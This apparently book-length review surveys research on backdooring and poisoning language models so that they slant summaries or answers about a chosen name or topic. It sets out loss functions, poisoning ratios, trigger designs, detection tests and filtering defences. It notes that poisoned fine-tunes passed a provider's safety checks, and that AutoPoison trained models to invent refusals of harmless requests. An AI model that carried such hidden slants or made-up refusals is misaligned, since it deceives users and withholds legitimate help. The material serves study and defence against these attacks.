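A loss is the total penalty that a training program tries to reduce. Let x be an ordinary article and y its summary, and let x\* and y\* be the same pair with the trigger swapped in. Let z be the label that the attacker wants from the classifier, such as "positive", and z̄ the opposite label. T stands for the usual penalty on the summary, which is low when the model gives the reference summary a high probability. S is the classifier's penalty, which is low when the classifier gives the stated label to the model's output. The loss for model spinning is then

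ℓ = αT(x, y) + (1 − α)S(x\*, z) + (1/c)[αT(x\*, y\*) + (1 − α)S(x, z̄)]

Each part rewards a different behaviour:

- T(x, y) rewards accurate summaries of ordinary articles.
- S(x\*, z) rewards positive summaries of articles that contain the trigger.
- T(x\*, y\*) rewards accurate summaries of articles that contain the trigger.
- S(x, z̄) rewards negative summaries of ordinary articles, to stop the positive slant from spreading to them.

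The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between summarizing well and slanting. The researchers used an existing algorithm to choose α automatically. The number c reduces the weight of the last two parts, and the researchers set it to 4 for the summarizers.

They also tried other values, and the results show why the last two parts are needed. Without those parts, 99.5 per cent of the summaries of articles with the trigger were positive, but they were useless as summaries. Their ROUGE-1 score, which measures the overlap in single words with the reference summary, was 1.8, compared with about 40 for a working model. The model had learned to get positive scores from the classifier by using positive words that had nothing to do with the article. At full weight (c = 1), the last two parts removed almost all of the slant. Only 43.1 per cent of the summaries with the trigger were positive,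 barely more than the original model's 41.2 per cent, and the share among ordinary summaries dropped to 21.7 per cent.

That drop comes from the fourth part of the loss, which pushes every ordinary summary towards the negative. This is odd in a method that should leave ordinary outputs alone. An observer sees no change if the push exactly cancels the spillover from the trigger, but a stronger push gives ordinary summaries a negative slant.

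### Results on summaries, continuations and translations

With the trigger word "Bolshevik" and c = 4, the two forces balanced well on BBC articles. The share of positive summaries rose from 41.2 to 65.3 per cent when the trigger was present, and was 40.3 per cent when it was absent. ROUGE-1 with the trigger was 40.2, compared with 41.7 for the original model. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the classifier judged to have the attacker's desired sentiment, for this and the other tasks.

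| Task | Original model | Spun model, no trigger | Spun model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of BBC articles | 41.2 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.7 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| Summaries of short dialogues | 52.3 | 50.7 | 75.8 |
| Summaries of patents | 83.6 | 44.3 | 91.7 |
| Summaries of articles from 38 news publishers | 48.9 | 48.4 | 51.3 |
| Continuations of news text (GPT-2) | 48.3 | 34.8 | 94.4 |
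| German–English translation | 31.2 | 31.5 | 53.6 |
| Russian–English translation | 34.5 | 34.5 | 48.1 |

The effect varies a lot. On the collection from 38 news publishers, by far the largest of the summary datasets, the trigger added only 2.5 points, and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7. On the patents, the trigger added 8.1 points, but the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell by 39.3 points, so the backdoor had its largest effect on the outputs it was supposed to leave unchanged. GPT-2 also became less positive without the trigger, by 13.5 points. The fourth part of the loss probably caused both drops. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the patent result only as similar to the others, but anyone who compared that model with the original would notice the difference without knowing the trigger.

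GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, produced the strongest slant and some of the clumsiest text, such as the repeated "fantastic" in the story about the lion. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 26.3 to 29.4 with the trigger.

Translation quality suffered most. The usual score, BLEU, counts the phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. It fell from 39.4 to 32.1 for German and from 29.7 to 25.2 for Russian. Translation leaves less room for changes than summarization does, especially in short texts, where one changed word can alter the meaning. The name swap also doesn't work when the article and the output are in different languages, so the researchers inserted the trigger at random. A model with a negative slant translated a Russian or German sentence about park rangers as a search for "a disgraced lion".

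The summaries of that lion's escape show that a slant can work very differently in different outputs. With a negative slant, the model added that the escape came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". The article does report such an attack, at another park, so the slant comes mainly from the choice of an alarming fact. With a positive slant, the model used slang that an editor would reject, calling the animal "a badass lion".

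Other examples contain errors that the scores miss. A positive summary of an election report from the Scottish town of Livingston begins "On the banks of the River Clyde", though the article never mentions the Clyde. It still scored higher on ROUGE-1 (37.3) than the original model's summary (32.1). In the first version of the paper, the spun model wrote that Michelin had bought a tyre business "for an undisclosed sum" when the trigger was absent, but gave the price as £1.5 billion when it was present, so at least one of the two summaries was wrong. ROUGE does not measure truth, as the researchers acknowledge, so the small drop in ROUGE is weak evidence that spun summaries are accurate. They also argue that propaganda can succeed without being true, because many people share an article after reading only the headline, but this does not show that the outputs remain correct.

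The slant can also come from classifiers that measure something other than sentiment. With a toxicity classifier, the share of toxic summaries rose from 31.3 to 48.9 per cent. The researchers also used an entailment classifier, which predicts whether a passage supports a given statement. With the word "success" as the statement, the share of supporting summaries rose from 14.6 to 43.4 per cent, and with "disaster" it rose by 38.3 points to 47.6 per cent. The entailment experiments covered only these two words, though an attacker might prefer a fuller statement, such as "Tarrow is honest".

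### Where the method fails

About a third of the BBC summaries with the trigger still had the wrong sentiment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give two main reasons. The effect depends on where the trigger appears in the article, which the attacker cannot control when other people write the articles. Some articles are so grim that no coherent summary could be positive. In the first version of their paper, they also mention that the model can fail by writing an ungrammatical string of positive words unrelated to the article.

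The attacker also had to trade accuracy against slant during training. Over 300,000 steps, ROUGE-1 with the trigger rose to 41.8, about the same as in the original model, but the share of positive summaries fell to 49 per cent.

These models are small and old by current standards. Each experiment ran on a single graphics card and was meant to finish within a day, and the summarizer has about a fiftieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. The researchers expected larger models to give better results. Their only test of this used a BART with 406 million parameters, which wrote better summaries but had a slightly weaker slant, with a rise of 19.8 points compared with 24.6 for the smaller model. One run at each size can't establish a trend, but the paper offers no evidence that spinning becomes more effective as models grow.

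The results support the central claim about newcomers in one important respect, because the slant appeared with invented names as well as famous ones. The method therefore does not depend on what the model already knows about its target.

### What remains after further training

An attacker can use a spun model directly, for example to post slanted summaries on social media. In an October 2022 blog post, *Adversarial ML Attack*, the security writer Bruce Schneier connected this with "persona bots", automated accounts that chat about gardening or knitting and only occasionally post something political. A model that behaves normally until a certain name comes up would suit such an account.

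An attacker can instead insert the slant into a model that someone else builds. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this in the version of their paper published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. They tried inserting it at three points, each time with a positive slant and BBC articles, and compared the results with the original 41.2 per cent.

The most effective method was a poisoned dataset. A spun BART wrote summaries of training articles with the trigger inserted, and a filter kept those that were both positive and reasonably close to the reference summary. The researchers added the resulting 79,960 slanted pairs to the 204,045 originals. When a clean model was trained on the mixture, 53.7 per cent of its summaries were positive with the trigger present. This was a rise of 12.5 points, about half the rise in the model that wrote the data.

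This experiment also resolves the circularity in the original argument, because once a spun model exists, it can write the slanted examples that an attacker in 2021 had no other automatic way to get. But the poisoning ratio was 28 per cent, far more than a contractor could normally contribute, and the paper does not test a smaller share.

The slant was weaker when the attacker tampered with a pretrained model and the victim then trained it to summarize. The attacker had to spin the model on a different collection of news, without knowing what data the victim would use. The rise was 6.4 points, and ROUGE-1 fell by 3.6, a larger drop than with either of the other methods.

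The weakest result came from a finished summarizer that the victim fine-tuned further on clean articles. The extra training cut the rise from 24.1 points to 3.6.

The first version of the paper presents much the same result as a defence. In it, clean fine-tuning reduced the positive share for the trigger "Twitter" from about 69 to 45 per cent, close to the baseline of 41. When the researchers first set a random tenth of the model's attention weights to zero, they needed only 5,000 steps of clean training instead of 50,000 to reach the same level. They suggested that a spun model is both hard to notice and easy to repair because it still does its main task well, which leaves clean training little to correct apart from the slant. The 2022 version presents the remaining 3.6 points as evidence that the slant transfers. Both descriptions are accurate, but a slant that small would be of little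 use to a campaign.

For Tarrow, the danger in these experiments comes mostly from people who control either the training of a model that voters use or a large part of its training data, and her supporter controls neither.

### Testing a model for spin

Standard backdoor tests, which search for inputs on which a model gives the wrong answer, don't help here because a spun summary may be acceptable. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore designed a test that measures only how much a name changes the output. The tester doesn't need access to the model's weights or prior knowledge of the slant's direction.

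The tester starts with a list of names that might be triggers and a set of ordinary articles. For each name, the tester has the model summarize every article with and without the name inserted, then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between the two lists shows how much the name changed the summary. The tester then averages the distances over all the articles to get one distance per name.

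Any name changes a summary a little, so the question is whether one name does so far more than the rest. Let d be the distance for a name and M the median distance for all the names. Let MAD be the median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a name's distance and M. The test flags a name if

(d − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24.

As an invented example, if M is 0.20 and MAD is 0.02, a name with a distance of 0.30 scores about 3.4, so the test flags it. Medians suit this test because a single extreme name hardly affects them.

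The researchers tried the test on three models with different slants, all triggered by "Twitter". Their list held 40 Fortune 500 company names, each a single token long. The test identified the spun models and picked out Twitter as the trigger. It also gave Facebook a high score, which the researchers attributed to the two names' similar meanings. If they are right, a slant tied to one company can also affect outputs about a close competitor, so a firm that paid for praise of its own product might also get praise for its rival's.

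The test's main weakness is that it can only find a trigger that somebody has thought to put on the list, and each extra name means summarizing the whole set of articles again. Testing 40 names on all 11,332 BBC test articles takes about 453,000 summaries. An auditor who starts from the largest American companies would never try "Tarrow", while one who starts from the official register of candidates would, but would have to test names from a great many elections.

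Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, call such a list potentially "unrealistic" and propose a test that doesn't need one. It searches for a small change to the model's weights that makes the model write toxic text in response to a few ordinary passages, then checks whether the same change has that effect on other passages. In a spun model it usually does, because the model has already learned to write toxic text and a small change is enough to bring it out. The test detected 90 per cent of the spun GPT-2 models and all the spun versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, and it flagged no clean models of either type. It detected 80 per cent of the spun versions of OPT, another model of that size. The tester needs the model's weights and must guess what kind of slant to look for. The experiments covered only toxic outputs, and mild praise of a politician may be harder to detect.

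Finding an unknown trigger is still difficult. *BackFlush* (2026) notes that most detection methods rely on repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search for triggers. The audit by Min and colleagues only requires asking questions. It puts the same question to several models in different wordings and flags a model whose answers are unusually uniform and disagree with the others'. This might suit Tarrow's case well, since other models would have almost no information about her and consistent praise from one of them would stand out. But Min and colleagues also began with a list of twelve sensitive topics, and somebody would have to add Tarrow to it.

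## Slanted training answers written by another model

By 2023, assistants such as ChatGPT could cheaply write slanted examples in the same style as ordinary instruction-tuning data, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's circularity argument no longer held. That year, two groups tested whether mixing a small number of these answers into a normal dataset would change the model trained on it.

### A hidden instruction that never reaches the training data

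In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) begin with a subject, such as Joe Biden, and an instruction to make answers about it "subtly more" negative or positive. ChatGPT writes several hundred varied requests on the subject, such as one to analyse Biden's health care plan. A second model, the teacher, answers each request with the instruction attached. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps each request with its answer. A model trained on these pairs learns to answer ordinary questions about the subject with the same slant, as if the instruction were still attached.

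The researchers tried this on Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama 7B fine-tuned on 52,002 instruction pairs. They replaced 520 of the pairs, a poisoning ratio of 1 per cent, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. They then gave the model 200 new requests about the subject, leaving out any that closely resembled a training request, and had ChatGPT label the sentiment of each answer. The table shows the percentage of answers with the intended sentiment. "Told to slant" means the model received the instruction openly.

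| Target and slant | Original Alpaca | Original Alpaca, told to slant | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher, told to slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 83.5 |

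When the slant was negative, the poisoned model slanted its answers almost as much as the teacher model that wrote its training answers. It also slanted them more than the original Alpaca did when instructed to, probably because small models follow such instructions poorly. When the researchers added ordinary answers about Biden instead of hostile ones, only 0.5 per cent of the model's answers were negative, so the change was not caused simply by training on more answers about the subject.

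Praise could not increase as much, because Alpaca was already positive about Biden and OpenAI more than 80 per cent of the time. Das and colleagues found the same limit when they retested the method on Llama 2 in 2026.

The slant lowered the quality of answers somewhat, but only on the chosen subject. GPT-4 rated the hostile model's answers about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3, and its answers about OpenAI at 4.4, down from 7.0. The teacher's ratings fell by about as much when it followed the instruction. On 218 general requests, the poisoned models scored between 5.0 and 5.2, compared with 5.1 for the original, so a standard quality test would have shown nothing wrong with them.

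### A brand name in unrelated answers

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, used a similar procedure, AutoPoison, to advertise. They took random requests from a set of 52,000 instruction pairs, added an instruction to mention McDonald's, and had GPT-3.5 answer them. They then removed the added instruction and trained Meta's OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on data in which 1 to 10 per cent of the answers were poisoned. They measured the effect by counting how many of the models' answers to 15,011 human-written requests mentioned McDonald's.

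Mentions of McDonald's rose with the poisoning ratio, and larger models were more susceptible. Inserting "at McDonald's" into existing answers by hand had less effect than using fluent answers written by the teacher model. When asked to name famous Swedish companies, a poisoned model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea. The mentions did not always flatter the brand, as when the same kind of model suggested a cologne that smelled of an Egg McMuffin with bacon.

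The researchers also had GPT-3.5 explain why it could not answer harmless requests. Models trained on these explanations made up new excuses. One declined to name the largest US state, saying it had no access to "real-time information". A developer might mistake such refusals for excessive caution.

AutoPoison worked about as well when Llama-2-chat-13B, a model anyone can download, wrote the slanted answers instead of GPT-3.5. An attacker therefore doesn't depend on a company that might refuse to write the answers or notice the requests.

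Shu and colleagues report that poisoning did little harm to the models' general ability, but their evidence for this is weak. The OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 25.4 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both before and after poisoning. Guessing among the four possible answers to each question would score 25 per cent, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose, and its unchanged score isn't evidence that poisoning leaves knowledge intact.

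### A small biased corpus that acts as a backdoor

Virtual Prompt Injection fits both routes that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov contrasted. Its poisoned examples are a small biased corpus of 520 short texts that all take one side and contain no planted code word. The trained model still behaves as if it had a backdoor, because the slant appears when a user raises the subject and is almost absent otherwise. The subject is both the target and the trigger. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "backdoor" loosely and that "targeted poisoning" would be the stricter term.

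The other 51,000 or so pairs probably confine the slant to that subject, like the ordinary examples in any backdoor's training data.

To measure spillover, the researchers tested the negative models on nine related subjects for each target. The model trained against Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5 per cent of the time, up from zero, and about Donald Trump 36.0 per cent of the time, up from 35.5. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind, with negative answers about DeepMind rising from 6.2 to 11.5 per cent. Negative answers about Anthropic, another competitor, rose by only one percentage point.

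These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, who also mixed slanted answers into Alpaca's data, at about 2 per cent, and found large shifts on other political topics. After Alpaca was trained on hostile answers about abortion, its share of negative answers fell by half a point on each of gun control, affirmative action and LGBTQ+ rights. A general shift to the right should have raised it.

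The difference may come from how the two teams wrote their training answers and tested their models. Chen and colleagues trained on answers with a clear ideological side, and their test prompt required the model to take a position. Yan and colleagues changed the tone towards one subject and let the model hedge. A model could pass Yan and colleagues' spillover test and still lean to one side when required to take a position, so the test shows that the change in tone did not spread to other subjects, but it does not rule out political spillover.

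AutoPoison has no topic trigger. Its poisoned requests were a random sample, so nothing distinguishes them from the clean ones, and the trained model may mention McDonald's in any answer. The choice of requests to poison therefore determines whether this method produces a backdoor or a general slant. Yan and colleagues tested this by attaching their anti-Biden instruction to random Alpaca requests. The resulting model was negative about Biden in only 10.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 44.5 per cent when all the training requests were about him. Few of the random requests gave the teacher model a reason to mention him.

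### Filtering the data for quality

An answer written to follow an instruction that was later deleted should fit the remaining question slightly worse than an ordinary answer does. Yan and colleagues used this as a defence by having ChatGPT rate every question-and-answer pair in the poisoned dataset. They kept only the pairs above a set score, roughly 9,200 of 52,002. The table shows what happened to the poisoned pairs. The counts are approximate and were calculated from the reported shares.

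| Target and slant | Poisoned share after filtering (%) | Poisoned pairs left of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 0.03 | 3 |
| OpenAI, positive | 0.13 | 12 |
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.15 | 14 |
| Abortion, negative | 0.70 | 64 |
| Abortion, positive | 0.90 | 83 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 1.14 | 106 |

The filter removed nearly all the hostile answers about OpenAI and Biden, and models trained on the remaining data were about as neutral as clean ones. It failed on answers praising Biden, whose share of the data rose from 1 to 1.14 per cent because ChatGPT rejected ordinary answers slightly more often than flattering ones. Both models trained on slanted answers about abortion also kept some slant after filtering.

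Shu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate samples of their poisoned data. Clean answers averaged 8.07 out of 10, answers that mentioned McDonald's 7.95, and the invented refusals 4.36. They did not test a quality filter, but one would probably catch many of the refusals and miss most of the advertising. To find paid praise, a developer would do better to group the data by subject and look for subjects on which all the answers agree.

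Correcting the model afterwards was less effective. Asking the poisoned Alpaca to avoid bias made almost no difference to the sentiment of its answers. For GPT-3.5, poisoned in the same way, the request reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29 per cent to 12 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for a clean model.

### How many examples it takes

When 26 requests paired with hostile answers about Biden made up 0.05 per cent of Alpaca's training data, the share of the model's answers about him that were negative rose from zero to 26 per cent. With 52 such pairs, it rose to 40 per cent. The effect levelled off at about 520 pairs, probably because some requests, such as one asking which president Biden served under, leave no room for a hostile answer.

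Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, also produced a strong slant with few examples. Anthropic's Claude 3 wrote questions about Biden and answered them as a Fox News personality might. The researchers trained models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were these answers and the rest were passages from books, then tested the models on 50 new questions about Biden. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on a hostility scale that also measured how specific and persuasive the answers were.

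OpenAI's automatic checks on fine-tuning let all four poisoned versions of GPT-4o through but blocked the version trained only on book passages.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples mixed with as few as ten poisoned ones. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned examples, which were stories or poems that included a chosen word, such as "Guatemala". The trigger was the task of writing from a title, with no special word in the request. Averaged over all the variants, 38.8 per cent of the texts the models wrote for this task contained the intended content. In their most vulnerable variants, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 per cent. The content appeared in about 0.5 per cent of answers to other tasks.

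A few poisoned examples are not always enough, however. Examples that mentioned the word five times worked about twice as well as those that mentioned it once. Tasks that gave the model more material were harder to poison. Average success fell to 12.3 per cent for stories that had to include supplied facts. A summary has to follow its source even more closely, so ten examples might have little effect on a summarizer like the one Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov spun.

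The training method mattered even more in these tests. Most used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. On three models, LoRA gave an average success rate of 43.1 per cent, while updating all the weights gave 4.7 per cent. Yan and colleagues found the opposite order, with their Alpaca negative about Biden in 44.5 per cent of answers after full fine-tuning and 33.0 per cent after LoRA. The two teams used different data and settings, so neither method is safer in general.

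Sun and colleagues found one easy precaution. Calculating the training loss on the request's tokens as well as the answer's cut the attack's average success rate from 38.6 to 17.7 per cent.

### Count, share and competing answers

It is unclear whether an attacker needs a certain number of examples or a certain share of the data. Each of these teams kept the dataset size fixed, so count and share rose together. Researchers who later planted 250 documents in pretraining data separated the two and found that the count mattered more, though their backdoor produced gibberish rather than slanted text.

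The teams also disagree about how the effect grows. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned preference data, which consists of pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-4o-mini revised some of the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the researchers added a trigger phrase, "What do you think?", to the matching requests. For mentions of Tesla by the model Qwen-1.5-14B, they fitted the equation

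log f = 154r − 7.36,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoning ratio. With natural logarithms, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the mentions by about 4.7.

Fu and colleagues' equation contradicts their conclusion that even a tiny amount of poisoned data can change a model dramatically. At a poisoning ratio of 1 per cent, it predicts that Tesla will appear in only 0.3 per cent of answers. At 3 per cent it predicts about 6 per cent, although the main experiment measured a rise of 65 points, and at 5 per cent it predicts more than 100 per cent, which is impossible. In Yan and colleagues' results, by contrast, most of the change came from the first 52 examples. This may be because a trigger phrase unrelated to the inserted brand is harder to learn than a negative tone towards Biden in answers about Biden.

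Another experiment by Yan and colleagues suggests that neither the number of hostile answers nor their share of the dataset is the best measure. They held the hostile answers about Biden at about 260, or 0.5 per cent of Alpaca's data, while replacing some of the other examples with ordinary answers about him.

| Added ordinary answers about Biden (% of dataset) | Negative answers about Biden (%) |
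|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5 |
| 0.25 | 29.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.5 |
| 0.75 | 14.5 |
| 1.0 | 13.0 |

The slant shrank by more than two-thirds when the balance of answers about Biden changed, even though the number and share of poisoned examples stayed the same. Alpaca's original data had only seven requests that mentioned him, so there were almost no other answers about him to offset the hostile ones.

This makes a newcomer such as Tarrow an easier target than a president. A large developer's training data may well contain balanced answers about Biden, but a few dozen slanted answers about Tarrow could be the only ones that mention her.

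### Whether larger models are easier to slant

Larger models learn more from each example, which could make them more vulnerable to a few poisoned ones. Yan and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned Llama models of four sizes with LoRA. The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0 per cent in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) to 40.5 per cent in the largest (65 billion). The share rose from 61.0 to 72.5 per cent for OpenAI and from 16.0 to 28.0 per cent for abortion.

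Bowen and colleagues ran the broadest sentiment test, on 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight families. After five passes through the data, larger models became more hostile to Biden on average. The estimated slope was 0.040 per unit of the logarithm of model size, with a standard error of 0.017. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scores about 0.09 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. After one pass, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest model was unusually easy to slant.

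*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of classifiers, used 100 poisoned examples to make models misclassify the sentiment of a text. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the one with 770 million.

Tests that count inserted words give less consistent results on model size. Fu and colleagues found that mentions rose by an average of 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model barely responded. Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship with size after accounting for the design of the poisoned examples. But Shu and colleagues also counted inserted words and found larger models more vulnerable, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

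The evidence suggests that larger models are somewhat easier to slant in tone, though size has a small effect compared with the attacker's choices. None of these teams found that size reliably protects a model.

### A single name or a whole category

Sun and colleagues also compared a fixed word with a category. In the fixed version, every poisoned text contained the same word or name, such as "1997" or "Michael Jackson". In the category version, each contained a member of a group, such as a country in Central America. The figures are averages over the 12 models, with five mentions in each poisoned example.

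| Inserted content | Fixed word or name (%) | Any member of the category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 64.5 | 77.9 |
| Person's name | 50.4 | 12.7 |

The models learned a general rule from the years in the training texts. The ten texts contained only seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average. With people's names, the models mostly repeated two or three from the training texts. Someone who wanted to promote one politician would only need the model to repeat a fixed name, but promoting a whole party's candidates might require training texts with many more names.

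The evidence conflicts on whether an unfamiliar name is easier to plant. Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was their easiest target because less had been written about it than about abortion. When Shu and colleagues compared several kinds of inserted content, an invented brand, "Snake Emporium", was mentioned more often than McDonald's. In Sun and colleagues' tests, by contrast, words common on the web tended to succeed more often. That correlation was weak (0.30) and rested on four very different items, including "birds" and "Guatemala". Birds fit into most poems, so their success may have little to do with how often people write about them. The invented brand is closer to Tarrow, but Shu and colleagues counted only mentions of it, not praise.

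A teacher model can write warm answers about Tarrow from her name and a line about housing. That information doesn't cover how she would vote on a particular development or what she did before she registered, so the teacher's answers to training questions about either will be vague or made up. A reporter could check a made-up answer with a phone call.

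## Trigger words and topic triggers compared on the same model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained summarizers to slant their output when the input contained certain names, and Yan and colleagues trained a chatbot to slant its answers on certain subjects. The two teams used different models, tasks and measures, so their results can't show which kind of trigger works better. Das and colleagues compared trigger words with topic triggers on one model, Llama-2-7b-chat, in more than 1,000 evaluations. Their targets were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and they took the requests from Yan and colleagues' published data.

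Most earlier experiments kept the poisoning ratio at 5 per cent or lower, as an outsider would have to. Das and colleagues assume the attacker is the model's builder, so they tested ratios of 5, 33, 50 and 100 per cent.

### The five training methods

Two of the methods use trigger words. Their poisoned requests are about the target and contain one or more planted words from a list of twelve that includes "lorry", "compliance" and "debug".

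- The *Composite Backdoor Attack* puts trigger words in different parts of the input, such as the instruction and the text that goes with it. The slant should appear only when all of them are present.
- *EmbedX* searches for an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) that sets off the slanted answer, then changes the embeddings of the real trigger words to match it.

The other three methods use the subject itself as the trigger.

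- *Virtual Prompt Injection* is the method in which a teacher model writes slanted answers to ordinary requests. The teacher here was GPT-4.
- *Plain fine-tuning* trains the model on slanted answers that Llama 2 wrote itself, mixed with ordinary answers to other requests.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) pairs each slanted answer with the model's original answer to the same request, and trains the model to prefer the slanted one.

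The researchers also ran each method with longer training answers, in which the slanted text follows an ordinary answer to the same question. They expected this mixture to make the slant harder to remove.

GPT-5-nano then graded how negative the models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The untouched model scored 0.13 on all three targets. A hostile slant should raise that score and a favourable one should lower it.

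### Hostile slants

Virtual Prompt Injection produced the most hostile answers, with an average score of 0.37, or 0.48 when the training answers were longer. The two trigger-word methods averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing a negative slant.

The results for the other two topic methods support this conclusion much less. Plain fine-tuning averaged 0.21, no better than the trigger words, and DPO averaged 0.29, or 0.26 with the longer answers. The table shows the average negativity for the three targets at each poisoning ratio, calculated from the reported scores for the shorter training answers.

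| Method | Trigger | 5% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Words | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Virtual Prompt Injection was the only method whose training answers came from GPT-4. The others used answers from Llama 2, a weaker model, and Das and colleagues suspect that the better training data explains Virtual Prompt Injection's lead. Llama-2-chat's developers also trained it to be polite, so the hostile answers it wrote about Biden may have been milder than GPT-4's. A fair comparison would train every method on the same answers. Until someone does that, the effect of the trigger can't be separated from the effect of the training data.

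Das and colleagues write that every method except EmbedX generally became more effective as the poisoning ratio rose, in contrast to earlier reports of a plateau. But their average score for Virtual Prompt Injection didn't rise. It was 0.40 at a ratio of 5 per cent and 0.39 at 100 per cent, and with the longer training answers it fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.48. These scores agree with the finding by Yan and colleagues that the effect levelled off at about 1 per cent.

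The longer answers made a large difference for one target, abortion. They raised its average score for Virtual Prompt Injection from about 0.23 to 0.49, level with Biden and OpenAI. Yan and colleagues had found abortion the hardest of the three to slant and suggested that the model had already been trained on too much text about it. If that were the whole reason, changing the format of the training answers should not have removed the difference.

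The highest score in the main experiment, 0.61, came from a model trained with DPO against Biden at a ratio of 5 per cent, but its general ability was badly damaged. Das and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The model scored 21 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the untouched Llama 2. Two of the other three DPO models trained against Biden on the shorter answers also scored below 25 per cent. Some of these models' apparent hostility may be incoherent text that the judge marked as negative.

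The DPO penalty suggests how this damage could arise. For one pair of answers it is

−ln σ(β(a − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here a is the change in the log-probability of the slanted answer since training began, b is the same change for the original answer, and β sets how far the model may move from its starting point. Training can reduce the penalty by raising a or by lowering b, and lowering b makes the model's own normal answers less probable. Das and colleagues set β to 0.01. At that value, a − b has to reach about 88 before the penalty falls to half its starting level, so widening the gap still reduces the penalty long after the model has begun to prefer the slanted answer. The longer training answers did less harm. They begin with the original answer, so the slanted and rejected texts share an opening. The corresponding Biden models scored between 40 and 43 per cent on MMLU.

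### What the trigger words leave untested

Das and colleagues suggest that trigger words did worse because training on them mainly changes the weights connected with those words, while training on a topic trigger changes the model more broadly. They didn't measure the weights, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a topic trigger should also cause more spillover onto other topics, but their only check on other behaviour was MMLU, which would not show whether a model trained to be negative about OpenAI had also become negative about Google.

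The experiment compares topics with twelve arbitrary trigger words, none of them a name, so it doesn't test the name triggers that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used. Very few users who ask about Biden would type "lorry", but voters who ask about Ines Tarrow, the invented council candidate, will type her name. The three targets are also all subjects that Llama 2's training data covered extensively.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. Das and colleagues repeated some of the work on the 13-billion-parameter version, but only with the Composite Backdoor Attack and plain fine-tuning. Both methods had about the same average results as on the smaller model.

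### When every training answer is slanted

Plain fine-tuning has a low average because it had almost no effect at three of the four poisoning ratios. The table shows its scores for each target.

| Target | 5% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Joe Biden | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| OpenAI | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

When half the training examples were hostile to OpenAI, the model's answers about the company were about as negative as the untouched model's. Its negativity score rose to 0.58 when all of them were hostile, higher than any score Virtual Prompt Injection reached. The larger model's score rose similarly, from 0.14 to 0.56. Das and colleagues don't discuss these increases beyond their general remark about poisoning ratios.

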